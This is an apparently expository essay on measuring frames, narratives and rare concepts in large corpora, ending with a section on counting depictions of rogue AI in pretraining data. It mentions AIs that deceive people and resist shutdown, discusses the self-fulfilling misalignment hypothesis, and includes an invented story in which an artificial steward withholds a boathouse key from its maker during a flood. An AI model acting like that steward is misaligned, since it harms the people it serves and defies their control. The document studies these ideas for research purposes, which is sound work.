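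Readers with less training differ more. In *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026) asked ten people, mostly graduate students, to choose the main frame of ten articles from this corpus. Together they chose three to six different frames per article, and for one article none of them chose the frame the original annotators had settled on. The researchers had picked the articles for variety, and a language model had labelled half of them differently from the annotators, so the average article may be easier to classify.

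The categories are also so broad that opposed frames can share one. An article claiming that immigrants take jobs and one claiming that they create jobs are both economic. Daffara and colleagues describe a study of texts about migration in which the cultural identity category leaned only slightly towards liberal writers. When the researchers split it into immigrants as a source of cultural diversity and immigrants as a threat to national cohesion, the first was clearly liberal and the second clearly conservative. Alonso del Barrio and colleagues cite survey papers that similarly criticize automatic methods, many of which find topics that researchers then call frames.

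#### How well programs detect frames

Word counts can be excellent at finding a topic and poor at finding a frame in the same articles. In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. A simple classifier that uses only which words occur identified the articles that were mainly about mpox with a kappa of 0.90, compared with 0.88 for the language model Claude Sonnet 4. For seven frames that the researchers defined, such as public health failure and global relations, the word classifier's kappa fell to 0.28 and Claude's to 0.63. Two human coders agreed at 0.57 in their first round and at 0.84 after discussing their disagreements.

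Claude's results varied greatly between frames. It reached 0.95 on a frame that covered racial disparities and whether the name "monkeypox" was stigmatising, a debate that is partly about a word. It reached only 0.42 on the frame about how strongly the authorities should respond to the epidemic, which the human coders had also found difficult at first.

Other recent results depend heavily on how the researchers defined the task. On the Media Frames Corpus, Daffara and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the right primary frame 46 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for a much smaller model trained on the corpus. In *Beyond the Battlefield* (2025), a small language model that listed all the frames in each article had an average precision of 0.39 and recall of 0.58. The model in *How Diplomacy Reshapes Online Discourse* (2026) applied only five coarse frames to Reddit posts about countries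 such as North Korea, and had an F-score of at least 75 out of 100 on every frame. Most of its errors were on posts that combined several frames.

Clear rules may help as much as coarse categories. In *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), a study of news about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh, two people labeled the stance of 153 items, such as reassuring or blaming someone. Their kappa was only 0.48. A third person then settled every disagreement by applying the written rules consistently, and a language model agreed with the resulting labels at 0.89. The model missed about 17 percent of the items that blamed someone, so the study treats its counts of blame as lower bounds.

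### The steward and the key

A narrative is even harder to locate than a frame, because its events may be chapters apart and each may look harmless alone. Here is a short invented example:

> Marten finished the steward in the winter after her father died, and gave it his voice. It lit the fires, kept the accounts and carried the keys. Every spring it asked when it might see the sea. "Next year," she said, "when we are out of debt."
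>
> In the ninth year it came across an old letter from the bank. Marten had been out of debt since the second. It put the letter back and lit the fires.
>
> That autumn the river came over the wall, and Marten ran down to ask for the key to the boathouse.
>
> "Next year," said the steward.

This is a version of "a made servant turns on its maker", and every part of that narrative has a counterpart in the story:

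| Part of the narrative | In the story |
|---|---|
| The maker | Marten |
| The made servant | The steward, which Marten "finished" and gave a voice |
| The servant serves | It lights the fires, keeps the accounts and carries the keys |
| The maker wrongs it | She puts off its one request with a false excuse |
| The servant finds out | It reads the letter from the bank |
| The servant turns on the maker | It withholds the boathouse key during a flood |

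The events also cause one another. The steward has the key because Marten trusted it with the house, and it uses the key against her because she deceived it. A reader could match each role in the story to one in *Frankenstein*.

Someone looking for such stories might search for "robot", "machine", "AI", "android", "creator", "rebel", "uprising", "revenge", "betrayed" or "refused". The story contains none of these words. A search for "steward" AND "key" would find it, but would also return many texts about airlines, trade unions and key stakeholders. The revolt consists of the steward saying "Next year". Marten says the same words, and a reader needs the rest of the story to tell that he is making a promise and the steward is refusing.

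Coders would still have to decide whether this story is about AI, since the steward could be a golem. They might leave it out if their rule requires a machine, but if the rule requires only an artificial servant, the word "finished" is probably enough to include it.

Embeddings trained to represent whole plots might find stories like this one. Researchers are actively developing them, including one of the teams that entered *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition on narrative similarity.

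#### Finding a narrative through its roles

Matching roles also helps with news. *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* (Otmakhova and Frermann, 2025) describes an article about climate change that mentions the strain of rising temperatures on animals. The article's heroes are researchers who deny that there is a problem, its villains are environmental activists, and its message is that the animals are doing fine. A mention of that strain would normally suggest a story with animals as victims and humans as villains.

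Otmakhova and Frermann had people label 100 American news articles about climate change. Labellers who chose directly from descriptions of 16 narratives agreed 37 percent of the time. Agreement on the resulting narrative was 63 percent when people instead identified its parts: the hero, villain and victim, which of them the article focused on, whether it promoted or resisted a solution, and what view of society it assumed. Labelling the parts was also faster.

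Language models did badly at choosing directly among the 16 narratives, and the best of six had an F-score of 34 out of 100. The weaker models often relied on stereotypes, naming environmental activists as heroes and pollution as the villain, although these articles rarely cast them that way. They also chose a narrative about the economic need for fossil fuels too often, presumably because the articles contained the words "fossil fuels". Results improved substantially when the researchers gave the models the correct roles. These models were from 2024, and newer ones may need less help. But models that read stereotypes into texts are a particular danger when counting stories about AI, because the stereotype is so familiar.

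### How story-like a training corpus is

Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, measured narrative features in Dolma, an open corpus of over 3 trillion tokens. They rated three-sentence passages on 11 dimensions that narrative theorists associate with stories, rather than labeling each passage as a story or not.

Five dimensions concern agency: focalization (how far the reader sees events through one character's eyes), emotion, cognition, change of state and conflict. Four concern setting: concreteness, sensory detail, and how firmly the passage places the reader in a time and in a place. Annotators rated these nine from 1 to 5. For the remaining two, they judged which of two neighbouring events came first and whether one caused or enabled the other.

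One researcher labelled 400 passages by hand, and two other people labelled part of the same set as a check. The language model Gemma 4 then labelled 25,000 passages. Johnson and colleagues used labels from Gemma to train NarraBERT, a pair of classifiers small enough to run on millions of texts. NarraBERT scored about 13 million passages from 3.7 million documents, which make up the NarraDolma dataset.

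| Dimensions | Measure | Agreement between people | NarraBERT compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (5) | Alpha | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Setting (4) | Alpha | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Event relations (2) | F-score | 0.90 | 0.75 |

NarraBERT agrees with a human reader nearly as well as a second human reader would on agency and setting, but does clearly worse than a second reader on how events are related. Its weakest rating was for sensory detail, with an alpha of 0.52.

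Most passages scored close to the minimum on all five agency dimensions, even though Johnson and colleagues had selected for narrative text. Scores for setting varied more, because dates and place names are common on the web. The features also formed groups. Passages that showed events through a character's eyes usually also showed that character's thoughts (a correlation of 0.82), but were slightly less likely to specify where and when the events took place.

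Reddit posts and the books in Project Gutenberg scored high on focalization and conflict and low on placing the reader in a time, while Wikipedia did the reverse. Texts about crime and law had plenty of conflict but rarely showed it from anyone's point of view. Still, a text's source predicts little about its features. The standard deviation of scores within a single source was, on average, 96 percent of that in the whole dataset. Within a single format, such as tutorial or personal blog, it was 89 percent. A developer who wanted to train a model on more of a certain kind of storytelling therefore could not do so just by adding more Reddit posts.

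This is the most detailed measurement of narrative in training text so far, but it can't show how often a given story occurs. Johnson and colleagues selected for narrative, so they warn that their figures do not give the prevalence of anything in Dolma itself. More basically, the scores describe how a passage tells its events, not which events it tells. A story in which a steward hands over the key and saves its maker from the flood could score much the same on conflict, emotion and setting as the one in which it refuses.

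The passages are also too short to hold most plots. The story about Marten has nine sentences, so it would make three passages. The first contains the making of the steward and its service, the second Marten's excuse and the letter that exposes it, and the third the flood and an odd reply. No single passage contains a servant turning on its maker. Johnson and colleagues average the scores of a document's passages, which gives a profile of the whole document but does not reconstruct the plot. To find the plot, a person or a model would have to read the story from beginning to end.

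### Patterns that no document contains

Some patterns exist only across a collection of documents, unlike a plot, which can be spread over a whole novel but is still contained in it. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 stories about rescues. A person rescues a machine in 900 of them, and a machine rescues a person in the other 100. Someone who read them all might get the impression that people act and machines need help.

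The 900 stories are consistent with the pattern, and together they produce it, but none of them expresses it alone. If one of them were moved unchanged into a corpus where machines do nearly all the rescuing, it would belong to a small minority, even though a story that expressed the pattern by itself would still express it there. A complaint in an essay that people always do the rescuing in such stories would express the pattern as an idea, but there might be only one such essay, or none.

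The question "how many documents express it?" therefore has no answer here, but a statistic about the whole corpus can describe the pattern. Let a be the number of events in which an AI acts on a person, and b the number in which a person acts on an AI. The share

a / (a + b)

shows who usually acts and who is usually on the receiving end. Computing it takes more than counting strings, since a program has to work out who does what to whom. It also has to do something about headlines such as "Files deleted at law firm", which leave out whoever did the deleting.

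The result depends on the mix of texts. Suppose novels contain 1,000 such events and an AI acts in 800 of them, while software manuals contain 1,000 and an AI acts in 200. The overall share is then 50 percent, so the corpus looks balanced although neither kind of text is. If a developer includes every novel twice, the share rises to 60 percent, even though the texts themselves are unchanged.

Gordon and Van Durme's comparison of crashes, described earlier, is a real example of such a pattern. An article about a plane crash does not imply that planes crash more often than motorcycles, but a corpus with more mentions of plane crashes than of motorcycle crashes can give that impression. Otmakhova and Frermann found another example in speeches by three heads of government during the first months of the Covid pandemic. They used a language model to identify the heroes in each speech, and healthcare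 workers were heroes for all three leaders. Angela Merkel also presented the general public as heroes, while Scott Morrison relied heavily on the government and scientific experts in that role. A single speech that praises scientists is weak evidence of how a leader usually assigns credit, and even the pattern across speeches is tentative because only six were by Morrison.

### Whether readers invent these patterns

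If a frame or plot has no definite place in the text, the reader may have put it there. Kunjar and colleagues warn that coders who stick to their first impressions may end up reporting "coder frames" instead of the frames in the news. In their study, agreement rose from 0.57 to 0.84 after discussion, which could be partly because coders talked each other into the same reading.

However, frames affect people who have never heard of framing. Entman describes an experiment in which Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble. When told that the same programme would let 400 people die, only 22 percent did. A search could detect that change in wording, but emphasis has similar effects. In surveys Entman cites, most people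 supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and most supported compulsory testing when it stressed public health.

These results show that frames in general are real, but a coder could still see a frame that isn't there. One check is whether new coders using the same written rules reach similar results. In the Media Frames Corpus, only one person worked on both the first and the last round of immigration articles, yet agreement rose as the rules and training improved. Another check is whether the labels correlate with something outside the text. Otmakhova and Frermann found that most articles from right-leaning outlets opposed action on climate change, while none from left-leaning or centre-left outlets did. Such a clear difference would be unlikely if the coders had made up the labels, unless they had guessed each outlet's politics and let that influence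 them.

Loose rules let readers find a narrative almost anywhere. A rule that requires only a maker, a servant the maker built and an injury would count a story about an inventor whose home-made lawnmower runs over his foot. If the rule also requires the servant to act for a reason, it excludes the lawnmower story but still counts the one about Marten's steward.

Someone who looks for enough patterns across a corpus will find some by chance. Among 100 patterns that are not really there, about five will pass a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate. A researcher can guard against this by looking for patterns in one half of the corpus, writing down exactly how to measure them, and then measuring them in the other half. Researchers with different interests will still look for different patterns, but that choice does not determine the results in the second half.

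## What samples and corrected counts can estimate

Once coders have a written rule for what counts as a story about an AI turning on its maker, they can estimate how many documents in a corpus contain one without finding them all. They read a random sample, calculate the share that fits the rule, and multiply that share by the number of documents in the corpus. This works well for common concepts. Rare ones require a very large simple random sample, and most of the methods below are designed to need fewer human readers.

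### What a string search can establish alone

A string search can show without sampling that a corpus contains a certain passage or kind of story, because one hit that a person has checked is enough.

Lexical search can also count things that have a fixed form. Tredennick and Webber, in *Keyword Search Isn't Dead. Searching With Keywords Alone Should Be*, recommend exact search for case numbers, product codes, names and quoted contract language. Both work for a company that sells legal search software combining several methods, so they have no reason to favor keyword search. The lawyer Losey, in *To Cull a Mockingbird*, calls keyword filters risky but thinks that searching for a name, especially an unusual one, can find nearly all the relevant documents in a simple employment dispute.

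For other concepts, checking a random sample of hits still gives a lower bound on the number of documents that express the concept, after subtracting a margin for sampling error. If 200 of 400 hits sampled at random from 1 million express the concept, the estimate is 500,000 documents and the lower bound is about 450,000.

Searches also reduce the reading needed to collect examples. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a coder must read an average of 10,000 random documents to find one that fits, but only two search hits if the search has a precision of 0.5. Coders can use these examples to test their rules or train a classifier. But all the examples contain the search terms, and Wankmüller (2022) warns in *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* that selecting documents with an incomplete keyword list can bias a researcher's conclusions. A sample can include hits as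 long as it also draws on the documents without hits.

### The cost of a random sample

Suppose coders read n documents at random and the prevalence is p, so that they expect to find k = np positives (documents that express the concept). When p is small, chance makes the number they find vary with a standard deviation of about √k. The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 standard deviations, which as a share of k is

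1.96 / √k.

For an estimate within 20 percent of the truth, 1.96/√k has to equal 0.2, so k = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96. If 1 document in 10,000 expresses the concept, finding 96 of them means reading about 960,000 documents. At a minute each, that is 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. A corpus of a hundred billion documents needs almost the same sample size as one of a hundred million.

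Lawyers have often assumed that a much smaller sample will do. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, criticise the belief that about 2,400 documents will measure anything to within 2 percent. The margin is 2 percent of the whole population, so it can be as large as the quantity being measured. In their example, about 2 percent of Canadians, or 760,000 people, believe that the earth is flat, and the margin is also 760,000. If 48 of 2,400 people surveyed held this belief, a more exact calculation would put the total between 562,000 and 1,007,000.

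A sample of this size may find no cases of something rarer. About 617 Canadians are diagnosed with cancer on a given day. A survey of 2,400 people would probably include none of them and would show only that the number was below 57,000.

### Sampling hits and non-hits separately

Sampling hits and non-hits separately makes better use of the readers' time. If a search of 1 billion documents returns 1 million with a precision of 0.5, the hits include 500,000 positives, but the number of positives among the other 999 million documents is still unknown.

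Suppose coders read 3,000 of these non-hits at random and find no positives. If the share of positives among the non-hits is m, the chance of finding none in n documents is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest m that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. Taking logarithms of (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, for small m,

m ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here it allows a share of up to 3 / 3,000, or 0.1 percent. Since 0.1 percent of 999 million is about 1 million, the search may have missed twice as many positives as it found. Its recall could be as low as

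500,000 / (500,000 + 999,000) ≈ 0.33.

More reading lowers the limit in proportion:

| Non-hits read, with no positive found | Most positives the search could have missed | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 999,000 | 0.33 |
| 30,000 | 99,900 | 0.83 |
| 300,000 | 9,990 | 0.98 |

These limits apply only if the coders find no positives. A single positive among 3,000 non-hits would imply an estimated 333,000 missed documents, with a 95 percent interval from about 8,000 to 1.9 million.

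Some non-hits are more likely than others to be positives, so coders can divide them further. They could use a program like the one King and colleagues built to suggest keywords for a much looser search. Suppose this search matches another 20 million documents, and 60 of 3,000 sampled from these are positives. That adds about 400,000 to the estimated total and means that the original search had a recall of at most about 0.56. But 979 million documents still match neither search. Even if coders read 3,000 of those and find no positives, the 979 million could still contain nearly a million. Although better searches can raise the lower limit on the total, coders would have to read many unpromising documents to reduce the upper limit.

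Grossman and Cormack also suggest searching the excluded documents with new keywords for kinds of relevant document that someone can anticipate. This can reveal a whole category that the original search missed. Because the documents found this way aren't a random sample, they can't be used to estimate how many other relevant documents were excluded.

### Correcting for an imperfect labeller

A language model can label many more documents than people can read, but its mistakes distort the count. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. It uses the model's sensitivity (Se), or recall, which is the share of positives it marks, and its specificity (Sp), which is the share of negatives it leaves unmarked.

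Let π be the true prevalence. The labeller marks a share Se of the positives and, by mistake, a share 1 − Sp of the negatives, so the share of all documents that it marks is

p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π).

Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

If a labeller has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99, and the true prevalence is 0.1 percent, it correctly marks 0.08 percent of all documents as positive and wrongly marks another 0.999 percent. The raw rate is about 1.08 percent, almost eleven times the true prevalence. Putting the right error rates into the correction formula gives 0.1 percent again.

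The trouble is that nobody knows the error rates exactly. If the researcher believes that specificity is 0.992, the same raw rate gives

(0.01079 + 0.992 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.992 − 1) ≈ 0.0035,

or 0.35 percent, three and a half times the truth. A specificity of 0.988 gives a negative prevalence. To measure a specificity of 0.99 to within 0.001, people would have to label about 38,000 negatives by hand, and an error of 0.001 would still move the estimate by 0.13 percentage points, more than the prevalence itself.

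*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a similar warning about a much better labeller. If 0.1 percent of posts break a rule and the labeller wrongly marks only 1 in 1,000 of the rest, about half the posts it marks are false alarms. Correcting for known error rates would remove the bias exactly. But rates measured on a convenient set of test posts can be wrong for the platform as a whole, for instance if the posts most people see are also the hardest to judge.

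The correction is less fragile when the thing being counted is common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.4 could judge whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. With these rates, the formula is (p − 0.032) / 0.840, where p is the share of pairs GPT-5.4 called similar. If it called half of all pairs similar, the corrected share would be about 56 percent, and one mistake more or fewer on the dissimilar pairs would barely change it. If it called 5 percent similar, the corrected share would be 2.2 percent, but one more mistake on the dissimilar pairs would make that 0.9 percent and one fewer would make it 3.4 percent. The study's confidence intervals allow for this uncertainty by redrawing the error rates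 thousands of times.

The formula is also unreliable when the labeller is poor, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. Sensitivity and specificity then add up to little more than 1, so the formula divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies every error. Researchers also can't safely apply error rates from one corpus or year to another. If a labeller's specificity is 0.99 on news and 0.98 on fiction, adding more fiction to a corpus will make the concept look more common.

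*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) shows one way to handle rare cases. It counts police reports of road crashes that document a pregnancy or harm to a fetus. Only about 1 in 1,000 reports does, so correcting a count over all of them would be meaningless, and the study screens them first. About 78 percent of the reports that pass the screen are real cases, which is enough for the Rogan-Gladen correction to work. The study then separately estimates how many cases the screen missed and adds them, but that estimate still depends on reading reports that the screen rejected.

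### Estimating a share without labelling each document

In 2010, the political scientists Daniel Hopkins and Gary King proposed a method that estimates the share of documents in each category without assigning individual documents to categories. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) mentions it among methods for this task, which is known as quantification.

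A simplified example with one word shows the principle. Suppose people label some posts about AI as joking or serious, and find the word "overlords" in 30 percent of the jokes and 5 percent of the serious posts. In the full collection, 10 percent of posts contain it. If x is the share of jokes, then

0.30x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.10,

so x = 0.2. One post in five is a joke, although nobody has said which ones. The equation is Rogan and Gladen's, with the word serving as a labeller that has a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.95. Hopkins and King use many combinations of words and can have more than two categories, which gives a system of such equations. They solve it for the shares that best fit the word patterns in the whole collection.

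The labelled posts don't need to contain the same share of jokes as the collection, which helps when the only labelled posts are from last year. But the method works only if people write jokes and serious posts the same way in the labelled posts as in the collection. If jokers have tired of the word and now use it in only 20 percent of their posts, the true share of jokes is a third, but the method still reports a fifth. The same drift in vocabulary makes string counts unreliable, and using more words helps only if some of them have kept their old pattern. Rare categories are hard for this method too, because a category that makes up 1 in 1,000 documents hardly affects how often any word pattern occurs in the whole collection.

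### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Newer methods let a machine label everything and use human labels to measure how far off the machine's total is. The simplest version comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. People label a random sample that the machine has also labelled, and the estimate is

machine's share in the whole corpus − (machine's share in the sample − human share in the sample).

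Suppose a machine marks 12 percent of a million documents. In a random sample of 1,000, it marks 125 and people mark 90, so it overcounts by 3.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from 12 percent gives a corrected share of 8.5 percent. The method doesn't assume that the machine is accurate or that its errors follow any pattern, because any bias also appears in the sample and the subtraction removes it. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the difference estimator.

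The margin of error depends mainly on how often the machine and the readers disagree. If the machine wrongly marked 45 documents in the sample and missed 10, the margin is 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the readers' labels alone. Without the machine, readers would have to label about 1,500 documents to get the same precision.

Most of this gain disappears when the concept is rare. With the labeller from the Rogan-Gladen example, machine and human disagree on about 1 percent of documents, but only 0.1 percent of documents are positive. False alarms then cause nearly all the variation in the correction, and the interval is about three times as wide as it would be with the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this with a weight, λ, that sets how much the machine's labels count. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it is the original formula. *Which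 Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine is biased. In this example the best λ is about 0.07, which reduces the variance by about 6 percent, so a labeller that correctly labels about 99 percent of documents saves only about 6 of every 100 human labels.

For rare concepts, the machine is more useful for deciding which documents people should read. Egami and colleagues call their method design-based supervised learning. Every document needs a known chance q of reaching a human reader, but the chances can differ. A model first predicts a label g for each document from the machine's labels and other information. If a person then reads the document and gives it the label Y, the method replaces g with

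g + (Y − g) / q.

Documents that nobody reads keep the model's value, g. If the model gives a document 0.2, and a reader who had a 1 in 100 chance of seeing it labels it positive, its value becomes 0.2 + (1 − 0.2) / 0.01 = 80.2. That makes no sense as a label for one document, but it makes up for the 99 similar documents that nobody read, so the average over the corpus comes out right.

In a corpus of 1 billion documents with 1 million positives, the same labeller marks 10.8 million documents, of which 800,000 are positives. If people read a sample of 3,000 marked documents, they will find about 220 positives and can estimate that the marked documents contain 800,000, give or take 100,000, without knowing the labeller's specificity. The other 200,000 positives are among the 989 million unmarked documents. A sample of 3,000 of those would more likely than not contain none, in which case the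 unmarked documents could still contain up to about a million positives. The researcher could therefore report a total between 0.7 and 1.9 million. That range is wide but includes the true count, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula gave 3.5 million when the specificity was off by 0.002.

*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several machine labellers with different costs. Its method assigns more human readers to the documents that the chosen labellers leave most uncertain.

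Egami and colleagues designed their method mainly for comparisons, such as whether one group of authors writes more hate speech than another. In one of their simulations, treating machine labels that were 90 percent accurate as correct produced 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40 percent of the time. When labeling errors differ between groups, they look like a real difference between the groups, and a larger corpus makes the researcher more confident in that difference without correcting the errors.

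Their guarantee fails if some documents have no chance of being read. If a researcher discards every document without a keyword before sampling, q is zero for those documents, and no weighting can recover what they contained.

### How lawyers estimate recall

Parties to lawsuits have argued in detail about how many relevant documents a search misses, because each side may have to hand over the relevant documents it holds. Keyword searches have not clearly improved since Blair and Maron's study. According to Grossman and Cormack, evaluations by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that search terms had an average recall of 57 percent in 2006, 22 percent in 2007 and 24 percent in 2008, on different sets of requests.

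Their model procedure divides a collection into four parts, and a lawyer reads a sample from each: 400 documents that reviewers marked as relevant, 400 that reviewers rejected, 1,600 that a classifier excluded and 1,600 that keywords excluded. The share of relevant documents in each sample, multiplied by the size of the part, estimates how many relevant documents that part contains. Recall is the estimate for the part marked as relevant divided by the total for all four parts.

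If a sample of 1,600 documents that keywords excluded contains no relevant ones, Grossman and Cormack conclude that at most 0.23 percent of all the excluded documents are relevant. The rule of three gives 0.19 percent. The figures differ because their interval allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end, while the rule of three allows 5 percent at one end. If keywords excluded 15 million documents, 0.23 percent would be about 35,000. In a corpus of a billion documents, it would be more than 2 million.

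Lawyers sometimes report only elusion, the percentage of excluded documents that are relevant. Grossman and Cormack show that this figure means little by itself, because it can be low even when a review finds nothing. If 1 percent of the collection is relevant, the elusion of such a review is also 1 percent.

#### The Biomet case

A federal judge in the Northern District of Indiana relied on such a percentage in 2013. Patients were suing Biomet over its hip implants, and Biomet had used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million before running a classifier to find the relevant ones. The patients' lawyers wanted it to start again and run the classifier on the whole collection. According to the judge's *Order Regarding Discovery of ESI*, samples indicated that between 0.55 and 1.33 percent of the documents without keywords were relevant, compared with 1.37 to 2.47 percent of the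 original collection. The judge concluded that a new search would find "a comparatively modest number of documents".

The midpoints of those ranges suggest otherwise:

- 1.92 percent of 19.5 million is about 374,000 relevant documents in all.
- 0.94 percent of 15.6 million is about 147,000 that the keywords excluded.
- The keywords therefore kept about 227,000, a recall of 61 percent.

William Webber, a specialist in evaluating search, reached much the same result in an analysis published six days after the order. According to Losey, Webber found that the keywords had removed over 40 percent of the relevant documents, so even a perfect classifier could not have raised recall above 60 percent. If a classifier had found 75 percent of the remaining relevant documents, overall recall would have been about 46 percent.

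Backstop LLP's *Federal court approves pre-predictive coding keyword filtration based on faulty math* (2013) combines opposite ends of the two samples' ranges to put the range around this figure at 22 to 82 percent recall. That range is too wide, because reaching either end would require both samples to be badly off at once, in opposite directions. The article also uses the halfway point, 52 percent, as a middle estimate, but calculating recall from the middle of each sample's range gives 61 percent.

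The ruling also rested on the judge's view that starting again would cost Biomet a million dollars or more, and that the likely benefit did not justify the expense. That may have been a fair decision even with a recall of 61 percent. But a recall of 61 percent means missing about four in ten relevant documents, which is not a modest number, and the judge could have calculated that share from the percentages in the order.

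In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) doubt that anyone can measure recall precisely in a single case. They say a sample of 385 or even 2,400 documents may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success. They also warn against reporting the recall of only one step. If keywords find 70 percent of the relevant documents, a classifier finds 80 percent of those, and reviewers recognise 75 percent of what the classifier passes on, the whole process finds 42 percent. A researcher who filters a training corpus by keyword and then reports a classifier's recall on the hits makes the same mistake.

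### Readers who apply the same definition

All these formulas treat the human labels as correct, but trained readers often disagree about relevance. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) describes a study by Ellen Voorhees in which three assessors judged the same 13,435 documents. Any two assessors agreed on only 42 to 49 percent of the documents that at least one of them called relevant. Voorhees concluded that a search could hardly do better than 65 percent precision at 65 percent recall, because people do no better when judged against one another.

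Two readers can still reach similar totals while choosing different documents, if each accepts about the same number of documents that the other rejects. This is more likely when the concept is common. When it is rare, nearly all the documents are negatives, and a reader who is slightly too generous can distort the estimate more than one who overlooks half the positives. Human readers have a specificity too, and if a reader wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 negatives, a sample of 3,000 non-hits will contain about three false positives. In the corpus of a billion documents, each of these represents about 333,000 documents, so together they wrongly add about a million to the estimated number of stories of AIs turning on their makers.

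More than one person should therefore apply the written rule to every apparent positive among the non-hits. Grossman and Cormack suggest a majority vote of three readers, though lawyers rarely pay for this. They also insist that readers should not know which part of the collection a document came from or how others judged it. Readers who know that the first reader marked a document positive may find the revolt in it more easily, so the second and third readers should get it mixed with documents the first reader rejected.

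## Counting depictions of AI and AI personas in training text

A count of stories in which AIs turn on their makers would be useful beyond literary history, because language models learn from those stories. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2025), suggested in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that text about treacherous AIs might make models treacherous. If the AIs in a model's pretraining text usually deceive people and resist shutdown, the model may predict the same of itself when it answers as an AI. This idea is called self-fulfilling misalignment, because researchers call a model misaligned when it acts against its developers' intentions.

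Training text that only describes an AI can change how a model behaves. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on lines such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When a prompt then told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German, which required it to combine the two statements and apply them to itself.

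It is less clear whether ordinary web text has such an effect. Turner told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though the mechanism was probably real. Models often misbehave in ways that look suspiciously like predictions in earlier blog posts and papers. But Turner admits that the predictions may have been accurate, or that researchers may notice only the behaviour they expect.

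Transformer estimates that the internet holds "thousands, likely millions" of stories, papers and discussions about rogue AI, which could be off by a factor of a thousand. Two studies from 2026 searched training text for material about AI and published exact figures, but neither set of figures measures how much text about rogue AI there is.

### A blocklist that flagged 9.30 percent of the text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested Turner's hypothesis by training language models from scratch on different versions of the same text. For one version, they wanted to remove everything about AI from 500 billion tokens of web text and from another 50 billion tokens for midtraining, a shorter second stage with longer and better documents. They did this with a blocklist of 685 terms in nine categories:

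| Category | Terms | Examples | What flags a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs from science fiction | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet | One term |
| AI safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | One term |
| AI companies | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic | One term |
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, transformer | One term |
| Intelligent entities | 128 | AI, robot | One term plus one from any category below |
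| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, deceives | Only with an entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, evil | Only with an entity |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | Only with an entity |
| Existential risk terms | 33 | extinction | Only with an entity |

The first four categories contain 221 terms, any one of which is enough to match a document. The two-part rule allows 128 × 336 = 43,008 pairs of an entity and a negative term, and the two terms can appear anywhere in the document.

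The blocklist flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data and 7.88 percent of the midtraining data. These figures do not measure the prevalence of anything, including text that portrays AI as dangerous. One reason is that Tice and colleagues also wanted to remove neutral text about AI, so even a perfect filter would have flagged a news item about OpenAI's new office.

Tice and colleagues write that they gave up precision in their filter to get high recall, and that they would not recommend the method for training a real product. "Transformer" can mean a kind of neural network or a piece of electrical equipment. One of the twenty most common triggers was the pair "agents" and "risk", which they treat as AI safety vocabulary, but an article about infectious agents or insurance agents could easily contain both words. Flagged documents were mainly about science, software, biology and ecology,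 and military and government matters.

As with the word filter for C4, long documents are especially likely to match the two-part rule. Suppose that an entity term and a negative term each turn up at random once in 10,000 words. A page of 1,000 words then contains both with a probability of

(1 − e^(−0.1))² ≈ 0.009,

or slightly less than 1 percent. A novel of 100,000 words almost certainly contains both. The figure of 9.30 percent also seems to be a share of tokens, since the filtered pretraining set has 453.5 billion unique tokens, exactly 9.30 percent fewer than 500 billion. If long documents were flagged more often, the share of documents was lower.

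#### Full recall on 230 documents

Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents by hand. In 230 of them, a misaligned AI or some other intelligent non-human came into conflict with people. The researchers designed the blocklist to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10 percent of the training data. It flagged 9.30 percent, a figure that partly reflects the limit they chose. A 5 percent limit would have required a different list, which would have flagged a different share of the same text.

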